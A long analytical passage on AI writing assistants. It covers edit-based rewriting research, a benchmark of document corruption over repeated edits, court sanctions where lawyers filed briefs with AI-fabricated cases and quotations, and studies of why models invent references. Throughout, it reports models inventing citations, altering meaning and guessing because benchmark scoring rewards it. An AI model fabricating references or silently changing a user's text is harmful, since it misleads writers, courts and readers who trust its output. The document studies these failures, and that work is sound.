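A model that proposes separate edits and leaves the rest of the draft alone has less opportunity to rearrange it. Asking for small edits doesn't always work. Abdulhai and colleagues found large changes even when their request was meant to keep changes minimal. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to propose separate edits in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to make posts from online debates more appropriate, which is a narrower task than improving an essay. They count a post as inappropriate if it uses deceptive or excessive emotion, doesn't take the discussion seriously, or is hard to understand.

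Software can compare any rewrite with its source text and list the differences, but those differences often depend on one another. Take this fictional post:

> Only an idiot would let a computer drive their kids to school.

Suppose an essay says "Only an idiot would let a computer drive their kids to school", and a model rewrites it as "I would not let a computer drive my kids to school". Software that tracks changes lists three edits: "Only an idiot" becomes "I", "not" appears after "would", and "their" becomes "my". A writer who accepts only the first edit ends up with "I would let a computer drive their kids to school", which is the opposite of what they meant. Replacing "Only an idiot" with "No careful parent" requires no other edits, so the writer can accept or reject it on its own.

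Ziegenbein and colleagues put each edit through three tests to reward edits of this kind. They based the tests on 172,692 edits that people had made to Wikipedia articles, news reports and scientific papers.

The test for similarity of meaning compares embeddings of the sentence before and after the edit. The edit passes if their similarity is above 0.6757, a threshold that about 99% of the human edits would meet.

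A classifier checks whether each edit leaves the sentence at least as fluent as before. Its training data included human corrections and the same corrections reversed, as examples of edits that make a sentence worse. About 12% of the edits it accepts make the sentence less fluent.

For the pattern test, software reduces the edit to a sequence of operations, such as keep, delete, add and substitute, without regard to what the words mean. The "No careful parent" edit becomes three substitutions followed by nine kept words. A tiny language model, trained only on such sequences from human edits, then estimates how unusual the sequence is, and the edit fails if it is more unusual than about 99% of human edits. Language models often propose replacing a long passage when only one word in it changes, and the test discourages this.

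The reward combines these tests with a score for the whole post. Let *E* be the set of edits that the model proposes, and let *h*(*e*) be 1 if edit *e* passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. The edit-level reward is the share that pass:

$$r_{\text{edit}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}h(e)$$

Software then applies only the edits that passed, and another classifier scores the appropriateness of the resulting post from 0 to 1. This score is *r*<sub>arg</sub>, which is 0 if no edit passed. The total reward is

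$$R=\alpha\, r_{\text{arg}}+(1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}$$

with α set to 0.5, so that both parts count equally.

Suppose the sentence about the idiot belongs to a longer post, and the model proposes three edits. Two pass, including "No careful parent", but the third leaves out a verb and fails the fluency test, so the edit-level reward is 2/3. If the post scores 0.7 for appropriateness after the two successful edits, the total reward is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 0.68.

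Some posts are harder to fix than others, so whether a reward of 0.68 is good depends on the post. The training method, group relative policy optimization, therefore compared eight sets of edits that the model generated for the same post. Sets with above-average rewards became more likely, and those below average became less likely. If the average was 0.55, for example, training made a set with 0.68 more likely. A small penalty kept the model from moving too far from its starting point, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Training went through 35,537 posts twice, for a total of 568,592 sets of edits.

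The tests can still miss a change in meaning. "I would let a computer drive their kids to school" is fluent, and Cao found that embeddings often give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. A small edit can also alter a factual claim. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an AI editor changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit only the original claim. Separate edits let a writer who reads each suggestion carefully notice such a change and reject it.

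### Small edits compared with full rewriting

Ziegenbein and colleagues tested the model on 225 inappropriate posts and compared it with versions of a 2024 rewriter, which uses an older model and produces a whole new post. The table shows how many edits passed all three tests and how many posts the appropriateness classifier then accepted.

| Model | Edits that passed | Posts accepted after all edits | Posts accepted after passing edits only |
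|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, prompt only | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1, trained with the full reward | 67% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, trained for appropriateness alone | 32% | 90% | 32% |
| 2024 rewriter, trained for appropriateness alone | 11% | 72% | 27% |
| GPT-5, prompt only | 62% | 62% | 40% |

When Llama was rewarded only for appropriateness, it fixed nine posts in ten, but most of its edits failed at least one test. With the full reward, its edits were much better, but it fixed fewer than half of the posts. The 67% figure somewhat overstates success, however, because the classifiers used to measure it also supplied the reward during training.

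GPT-5 came close to that figure without special training. It received the same instructions, to work sentence by sentence and list each problem phrase with a replacement and a reason. Writers can't usually train a model, but they can ask for changes in this form.

Human ratings also suggest that the training added little to the prompt. Three native English speakers rated 200 edits on a five-point scale. For human-likeness, the trained model averaged 4.46, Llama with only the prompt averaged 4.42, and a 2024 rewriter that weighted appropriateness and similarity equally averaged 3.97. The trained model was significantly better than the prompted one only on fluency, by 4.46 to 4.38. The raters didn't agree very closely, which makes such small differences hard to interpret. Some of the trained model's edits were bad, such as one that changed "the one cardinal" to "the person cardinal".

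Feeding the edited posts back into the model for 11 rounds raised the share of accepted posts from 42% to 66%. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe this as close to full rewriting, which is fair compared with the 2024 rewriter's 72% but not with the 90% that their own appropriateness-only version achieved. Raters who compared four versions of 100 posts for overall quality ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time.

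The final version was also much further from what the author had written. Over the 11 rounds, similarity to the original post fell from 0.74 to 0.50 on a standard measure, although each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that repeated editing pushes posts towards a generic appropriateness and away from the author's intent. The raters had little reason to object to this change because they hadn't written the posts.

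### Damage over many edits

A text might eventually stop changing much if the request stays the same. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that repeated refinement moves scientific prose towards a style that the model tends to produce, after which most further changes are small. But people who work on a document for weeks usually vary their requests. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, simulated this kind of work with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 types of document, including Python code, accounting ledgers, recipes and fiction.

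To measure damage without writing a correct answer for every edit, they used pairs of edits in which one reverses the other. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges the files into one ledger in date order. If *s* is the original document, *M* the model, and *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> the two instructions, the document that comes back is

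$$\hat{s}=M(M(s;x_1);x_2)$$

A perfect model would return the original content, so any difference between *ŝ* and *s* counts as damage. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the input also contained related files that the edits didn't require.

A separate program for each type of document extracts the content and compares it with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each make up 40% of the score and tips the other 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table gives the average scores out of 100 for three of the strongest models of spring 2026 and for the much older GPT-4o.

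| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three newer models lost 25 points on average, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25% of the content. The scores are weighted, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Most of the loss came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no such drop. The strongest models mainly altered content instead of deleting it, so a user who checks only that nothing is missing could overlook the errors.

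In a smaller test, GPT 5.4 scored 87 after repeating the same round trip ten times, but only 67 when the requests varied. This fits the finding that repeated refinement eventually stabilizes, since each new kind of request gives the model new ways to make mistakes.

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and for running code. All four did worse with the tools, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. A model with such tools can change one line and leave the rest of the file untouched, but these models often wrote out files themselves instead of using code to make the changes. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026, points out that the set-up was simplified and that commercial systems can limit the damage by checking the results, but it gives no figures for such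 systems.

### Prose and newer models

Python code survived best, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Prose tended to do modestly worse than more structured formats. Laban and colleagues examined single round trips by GPT 5.2 and measured how prose-like each document was by its share of function words, such as "the" and "of". More prose-like documents scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. But creative and media documents, which had the highest share of function words, scored 94.4 on average, ahead of structured records at 91.5.

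The benchmark measures whether content survives precise changes to a document, such as splitting, sorting and converting it. Its scores don't cover what happens when a student asks for better prose. Laban and colleagues excluded requests such as "improve the writing style" because many different results would be acceptable and no instruction could reliably reverse them.

A single essay would probably suffer less than these documents because it is shorter. In a test on five types of document, GPT 5.4 scored 91 after 20 edits when the documents were about 1,000 tokens long, and 60 when they were about 10,000. A typical ArgRewrite first draft is shorter than even the 1,000-token versions. But the five types, which included calendars and playlists, were lists of entries rather than arguments.

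Models improved quickly up to the spring of 2026. After 20 edits, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, GPT 5.1 scored 60.5, GPT 5.2 scored 66.1, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5. Later models may well do better, but neither the original study nor Microsoft's follow-up tested them. *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark in which AI agents edit files in their native formats, still found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of more steps and preserve more of a document's structure.

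## Legal briefs that gained false citations during editing

Some lawyers have asked chatbots to improve their briefs, the written arguments they submit to courts, and judges have then looked up the citations. When a judge finds a case that doesn't exist, the judge usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court shouldn't impose a penalty. In their answers, sometimes given under oath, lawyers describe how false citations got into a draft that a person had written, though they have a strong incentive to present their own conduct favorably.

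### Two extra cases in a reply brief

Green Building Initiative, an Oregon non-profit, persuaded a federal court in 2025 to strike two counterclaims against it. State law entitles the winner of such a motion to reasonable legal fees but sets no time for awarding them, and the non-profit asked for $29,061.50 straight away. Its opponents wanted the court to wait until the whole case was over. The non-profit's lawyers replied that federal courts applying the Oregon law had consistently awarded fees immediately, and cited two decisions.

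In *Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Interim Attorney's Fees*, Judge Michael Simon reported that the first cited case, *Stell v. Cardenas*, does not exist. Its case number belongs to a different dispute, which Simon had handled and which ended 17 days before the supposed decision. He called the second case, *Page v. Parsons*, "almost real". A case of that name does concern the same Oregon law, but a state appeals court decided it in 2012, while the brief placed it in a federal court in 2017. The volume and page number in the brief lead to a death penalty case from Missouri. The real *Page* also doesn't support the brief's claim, because it doesn't discuss when fees are due and a state decision couldn't show what federal courts do.

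David Bernstein, the lawyer who wrote the brief, explained the error in a declaration. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes it at length in *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI*. He had found authorities on Westlaw, a legal database, and put some of them in his draft. He then copied the portions without client information into Microsoft's Copilot, told it to improve the writing and pasted the results back. He was in a rush because of a terminal illness in his family and didn't review the new version carefully. He wrote that he would otherwise have noticed *Page v. Parsons*, which Oregon lawyers cite often. The *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025), filed by his law firm, Buchalter, calls the task "wordsmithing" and states that he learned of the added cases only from the judge's order.

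The account resembles what Huber and Niklaus reported about Llama, which added references to essays that already cited sources. Bernstein may have written the sentence about federal courts himself, with Copilot adding cases to a claim that had no support, or Copilot may have added both the claim and the cases. The claim had some basis, but not enough to show a consistent practice. Buchalter found one real Oregon case in which a federal judge awarded fees about two months after a similar ruling and three years before the case ended.

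Buchalter proposed to write off its client's fees for the brief, reimburse the opponents for any reasonable fees that the false citations had caused, continue training its staff on AI and donate $5,000 to legal aid. Bernstein would take extra courses on generative AI. Two days later, Simon (2025) wrote in *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause* that he was satisfied with these remedies and would not impose formal sanctions. He had already refused the fee request as premature. His one-page order makes no finding about what Bernstein had asked Copilot to do.

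### Twenty-one false quotations

*Noland v. Land of the Free* involved many more errors. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent in Los Angeles, sued two property owners over pay and commissions and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed, and the California Court of Appeal ruled against her in September 2025. APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a transport association's reading list, reprints the opinion. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were false. Most of the cases exist, but the quoted words aren't in them.

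One passage cites *Heckert v. MacDonald* for the view that courts should punish a party who exploits procedural rules through "frivolous litigation tactics". The case is actually about whether a real estate broker had to pay some clients' legal fees. The words "frivolous" and "tactics" don't appear in it.

Another false quotation fits the lawyer's needs suspiciously well. The property owners had asked twice for a judgment without a trial, and a judge had denied the first request only because it came too late. Mostafavi wanted to argue that they couldn't try again. His brief quotes *Schimmel v. Levin* as stating a rule against repeated requests that applies even when a court denied the first on procedural grounds, as had happened in his client's case. *Schimmel* never mentions such requests. A lawyer looking for a real quotation on this point would probably have found the 2005 California Supreme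 Court decision that settles it, which lets judges reconsider their earlier rulings and so defeats Mostafavi's argument.

At the hearing, Mostafavi said that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and then run them through other AI tools (Claude, Gemini and Grok) to check for errors. He admitted that he hadn't read the enhanced versions before filing them. Mixon (2025), a managing attorney at the same court, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the four tools amplified each other's fabrications. The opinion supports only the weaker conclusion that the checks didn't stop the false quotations. It doesn't report what Mostafavi asked the other tools or whether any of them flagged a problem that he ignored. Automated citation checking is a different task from asking a second chatbot to look for errors, and it requires access to the cases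 themselves.

Mostafavi asked the judges to let him correct the briefs instead of fining him. They refused, ordered him to pay $10,000 and had the clerk send the opinion to the State Bar, which licenses lawyers. The judges awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers. WisBlawg (2025), a law blog at the University of Wisconsin, points out that they hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

### Whether editing explains the errors

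"Enhanced" could mean anything from correcting punctuation to finding cases. Mostafavi acknowledged in his written answer to the court that he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds much more like a request for citations than for better prose. *Noland* is therefore good evidence that a lawyer can start with his own draft and finish with a brief full of quotations he has never seen, but it only weakly supports the claim that models invent references when someone asks only for editing.

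Bernstein's account is more useful because the request he describes is narrow and only two cases were new. The account was embarrassing because he had to admit breaking several of his firm's rules on AI, but it was also the firm's main argument for leniency. Buchalter contrasted him with lawyers who had deliberately used a chatbot for research, and cited two cases in which courts had been lenient toward lawyers who used AI for editing. In *Dastou v. Holmes*, a Massachusetts lawyer said she had used ChatGPT to check spelling and grammar and to format jury instructions, and was unaware it had changed anything else. The court required a course on drafting jury instructions. In *Vita Law Offices v. Lockridge Grindal Nauen*, a Florida lawyer said Copilot had inserted false quotations during editing, and the court accepted his offer to take at least four courses.

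No prompt log is public for either Bernstein or Mostafavi. A blogger at The Volokh Conspiracy found Bernstein's explanation quite plausible but couldn't vouch for it, which seems about right. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports an audit that found no formal citations unless someone asked for them. That counts slightly against Bernstein's explanation, although the audit tested a different task.

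Other courts have also disbelieved lawyers who minimised their use of AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) considered a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first blamed publicly available versions of the cases, without mentioning AI. When the court asked her directly, she said she had used it to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges searched the case summaries on three of the websites she named, found none of the false quotations and concluded that she had used AI to draft much or all of the brief. They fined her $2,500. They disbelieved her largely because her answers were evasive, and did not need to test whether asking AI to reorganise a brief could produce such quotations. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), Ninth Circuit judges found that lawyers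 had knowingly or recklessly made false statements at every later step, including about where the nonexistent cases had come from.

In the best-known attempt to blame editing software for false citations, the lawyer Glenn Ellis later changed his explanation. His brief cited nine cases, of which four didn't support his point, four came with fabricated quotations and one didn't exist. According to Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* (2025), he at first suspected that the writing assistants Grammarly and ProWritingAid had inserted errors, including quotation marks around passages he had meant as paraphrases. In a later explanation quoted in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, he said he had searched for cases with an AI tool from the legal database Lexis, pasted its output into the brief without checking it, and only then edited the text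 in ProWritingAid.

In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Ellis had relied only on the research tool to find his authorities. He ordered Ellis to pay the opponent's legal fees for two filings. A writing assistant could conceivably turn a paraphrase into a false quotation by adding quotation marks, but that wouldn't explain the nonexistent case or the four real cases that didn't support what Ellis had written.

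### A lawyer who published his prompts

A patent dispute in Kansas shows what the missing prompts might have contained. Sandeep Seth, a lawyer for Lexos Media IP, estimated that people had written about 95% of his brief. The opponent, Overstock, wanted the court to exclude an expert witness who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image". In Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), Seth reproduced the two prompts he had given ChatGPT, neither of which asked it to edit anything. The first described the problem and asked it to use case law to "fashion an argument" for keeping the expert's report. The second told it to take the role of a judge and write an order in his favour "with caselaw support".

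ChatGPT answered the first prompt with five cases and a quotation for each. The federal judge in Kansas hearing *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com* (2026) could find no trace of one of the cases, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. ChatGPT also quoted *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* as holding that courts shouldn't exclude an expert merely for using an incorrect definition of a patent's terms. That sentence isn't in the decision, and the appeals court upheld the exclusion of testimony that relied on an incorrect definition. The invented quotation therefore contradicted the ruling, much as the *Schimmel* quotation in *Noland* concealed the law that decided the case.

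Nobody could have told from the finished brief alone how the false cases got in. A lawyer had written nearly all of the text, and the citations supported his argument, as they would have if an editing tool had added them without being asked. Only the prompts show which happened. They are Seth's own transcription, with the misspellings corrected, and they don't account for the made-up quotations from three other patent cases, which the court noted he hadn't explained.

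### How common such filings are

Nobody appears to keep a separate count of filings in which lawyers blame editing. The total usually comes from a database of court decisions dealing with AI-fabricated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July of that year, and 404 Media counted more than 410 in September. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* reported over 1,200 worldwide by the spring of 2026, about 800 of them from US courts. Many involve people who represent themselves. The *Fletcher* opinion excludes those people and gives a figure of 239 cases involving US lawyers in February 2026.

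These numbers don't measure how often a model adds a false citation, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers run through one. Charlotin suspects that many cases go unrecorded because they embarrass everyone involved. When 404 Media reviewed the explanations in dozens of cases, it found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants, rather than edits made by a model.

In March 2026, lawyers suing Amazon over supplement labels told a Seattle judge that an AI tool had introduced a false citation while they used it to "harmonize" drafts of a brief. Riley (2026), in *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination*, reports that the associate who checked the citations then missed it. Merging drafts is a form of rewriting, so this case is closer to Bernstein's account than to Seth's. The lawyers' first apology, described in Law360's *Amazon Shoppers' Counsel Admit To AI Errors In Motion* (2026), had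 attributed the errors more generally to one lawyer's use of AI. Amazon pointed out that the corrected brief that came with the apology still cited a nonexistent subsection of a statute twice, but allowed that this might have been human error.

### A writer who asked for references

Outside the courts, Marjorie Hlava, the founder of an information company, described a small test in *Trying to Write a Paper with LLM Assistance*, a 2025 post on a publishing blog. She gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini seven paragraphs on the future of XML, a format for structuring documents, and asked for help with punctuation and sentence structure. Unlike Bernstein, she also asked each model for references.

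ChatGPT changed her article the least, keeping her thesis but putting the text in outline form. It produced 22 citations across the text and a reference list, but those in the text didn't match those in the list. None of the links in the list worked, and she couldn't find the authors, titles or journals anywhere. Claude rewrote her conclusion and added opinions she didn't hold. She said its references were real, but they suited Claude's version of the article rather than hers. Gemini's first attempt ignored her main topics and offered a few general sources, such as a UNESCO recommendation on open science. Its second left a placeholder for her to insert relevant citations, which she called a cop-out, though it made the missing citations obvious to a reader.

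Hlava tested only one article, her conversations with each chatbot differed, and her record isn't consistent. In the comments she wrote that only Gemini had found valid citations, which contradicts what the post says about Claude. Still, the most faithful rewrite had the worst references, so recognising their own argument in a rewrite gives writers no reason to trust its sources. The trial can't show that rewriting caused the inventions, because Hlava says her prompt was "Please add statistics and references for this paper", followed by the text.

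## Why models produce references that do not exist

The references that ChatGPT gave Hlava looked real, and so did *Stell v. Cardenas* in Bernstein's brief. A model can produce such references because each part can be likely even when no real work has all of those parts.

### One invented reference, field by field

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a method of grouping customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The prompt also specified the citation format. One of the papers GPT-4.1 listed doesn't exist.

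| Field | What GPT-4.1 generated | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | At least the first two names belong to authors of a real study |
| Year | 2010 | Made up |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A real title begins "RFM and CLV"; the rest is made up |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
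| Volume, issue and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Made up |

The format is the easiest part to predict. Reference lists follow a few fixed patterns, so once the model has generated the last author's initial, a year in brackets is very likely to come next. The topic narrows down the rest, since an answer about RFM is likely to contain the names of marketing researchers, a title with "RFM" in it and a marketing journal. Grouping the tokens into fields gives

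$$P(\text{reference}\mid\text{topic})=P(\text{authors}\mid\text{topic})\times P(\text{year}\mid\text{topic, authors})\times P(\text{title}\mid\text{topic, authors, year})\times\cdots$$

A language model can assign a fairly high probability to each part of a reference, given the parts before it, even if no paper has that combination of authors, year and title. Without retrieval, the software never looks the paper up.

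Suppose the training text contains only two papers on a topic, with different authors, titles and journals. Picking an author, a title and a journal separately gives eight possible combinations, but only two are real papers. A model that picked at random would produce a nonexistent paper three-quarters of the time, using only real names and titles. Real models do better because they generate each field based on the earlier ones. The improvement depends on how firmly training has linked a title to its authors.

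### How often other papers cite a work

Niimi tested this link by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looking up all 100 by hand. Of these references, 15 were fully correct, 68 referred to real papers but contained errors, and 17 were invented. Niimi used each paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details had appeared in the training text.

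Among the real papers, the generated details were more accurate when the paper had more citations, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. On a fitted curve, accuracy reached its halfway point at about 90 citations, and the least-cited paper in the group with nearly perfect details had 1,248. Niimi treats 1,248 as a threshold above which GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word, but the study also includes faulty references to papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the reference to the most cited of these, the model combined a famous paper's authors with a title resembling that of a survey of the same field.

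Niimi's study is good evidence that GPT-4.1 reproduces famous references more accurately, but not direct evidence that obscurity leads to invention. Niimi split the references at the median citation count and scored each from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct). The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. Nobody can have cited an invented reference, and these averages are consistent with all 17 being in the less-cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

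Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals did. Year accuracy showed no relationship with citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model estimated the year from when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation is that the model followed the prompt, which called for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. In all four faulty references that Niimi compares with the originals, GPT-4.1 gave 2023 for papers from 2020 to 2022.

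### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why a base model would make factual errors even if its training text contained none. Its main example is birthdays, which a model can't work out from a person's name and can learn only from a text that states them.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further statements would then concern people whose birthdays hadn't appeared at all. A base model learns to imitate the text, so it also states birthdays for such people, at about the same rate. It has no information about the right date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The result is

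$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once. |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. With sr = 0.2, |*E*| = 364 and a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about 0.005, so the model errs at least 19% of the time, minus δ. (The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.)

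A broader theorem in the same paper covers other kinds of error. It treats the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small correction terms, the model's rate of false output is at least twice the classifier's error rate. So anything that makes true statements hard to distinguish from false ones, including poor storage of information in the model, leads to false output.

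Published works differ from birthdays because authors publicise them. A reference can appear in CVs, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to their own argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They reply that a neural network may simply be a poor way to store titles compared with a database. That is consistent with the broader theorem, but it means the argument about one-off facts explains little about invented references. Niimi's results support this, since GPT-4.1 still made many mistakes about papers that had probably appeared in its training text dozens of times. The argument may apply better to a narrower fact, such as which paper supports a particular sentence in a student's essay.

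Another objection is about what counts as an error. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework defines truth only by what the training documents contain. A model trained only on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it cited a real paper that Wikipedia never mentions. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst define which statements are errors.

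Neither version of the lower bound on errors makes invented references inevitable, because the bound applies to a base model whose probabilities closely match its training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it no longer imitates that text. Developers could therefore train a chatbot to decline to give a citation when it has no reliable reference.

### Grading that rewards guessing

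Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to do so because of how they compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for guessing is

$$p\times 1-(1-p)\times L$$

Declining always scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this to a model that can give a reference or decline.

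| Chance that the reference is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score for declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a test gives one point for a correct reference and zero for a wrong one or for declining, a model scores better on average by giving a reference with a 30% chance of being right than by giving none. If a wrong reference loses three points, the model should decline unless the chance is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

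In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how this could affect a developer's choices. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 4,326 factual questions, then tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but its share of right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, although it prevented about four wrong answers for every right answer lost. The same conflict appeared with all four models, but it disappeared when the prompt stated how the test would score wrong answers and refusals.

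These results show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that such scores caused models to guess, because developers don't necessarily train on the scores they use to compare finished models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the cause, because it changed the reward during training. Moderate credit for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The tests included maths problems but not references, so they support the general argument more than its application to citations.

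### Familiar names

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, and research by Anthropic suggests how this can fail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found that features for being unable to answer are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress them. When a name is unfamiliar, the default features stay active and the model declines.

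The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. The researchers suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written. In another test, they artificially activated the familiarity features for a made-up person, which made the model stop declining and claim that he played chess.

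The study covers one model and a handful of prompts. But if other models work similarly, citations to well-known researchers may be particularly risky, because whether a model declines to answer depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the paper exists.

### How often models invent references on request

Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. That 2026 audit tested ten newer models, though most were small or mid-sized. It asked them for either foundational or recent papers on about 100 topics and checked the references against three scholarly databases. Each reference was scored out of 100 on how closely its title, authors and year matched a database entry. The headline rates count every reference below 80 as hallucinated, while the looser rates count only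 those below 65.

| Model | Hallucinated, strict rule | Hallucinated, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

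The looser rates are probably more accurate. In a check of 75 references with scores between 65 and 79, 71 were real. Most of the references classed as hallucinated under the strict rule were therefore probably corrupted references to real papers.

The strict rate was 26.6% in AI and language technology, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. The reported error rate was 74% for requests for recent papers and 55% for requests for foundational ones, which fits the idea that models reproduce well-known papers better. Both figures are above the overall rate of 42%, so they can't cover the same set of references as that rate. One possible reason is that some prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from, which would lower the overall rate.

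The prompts also encouraged guessing. They included an instruction to cite only papers the model was confident existed, but they also required at least eight. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest rate of invented references, produced fewer than half as many references as most of the other models.

The audit also tested whether agreement between models could identify invented references. Titles produced by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for two models and 95.6% for three or more. Among titles from three attempts by the same model, those that appeared at least twice were real 88.9% of the time. Agreement helps because a real paper is mentioned in the training text of several models, while an invented title can change with each attempt. But the models could also have agreed because they chose from the same supplied list, which would make the method look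 better than it is. The method would also reject many real but obscure papers, and it can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

The newest fabrication rates come from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder and asked 26 models without web search to supply the missing reference. They counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four indexes.

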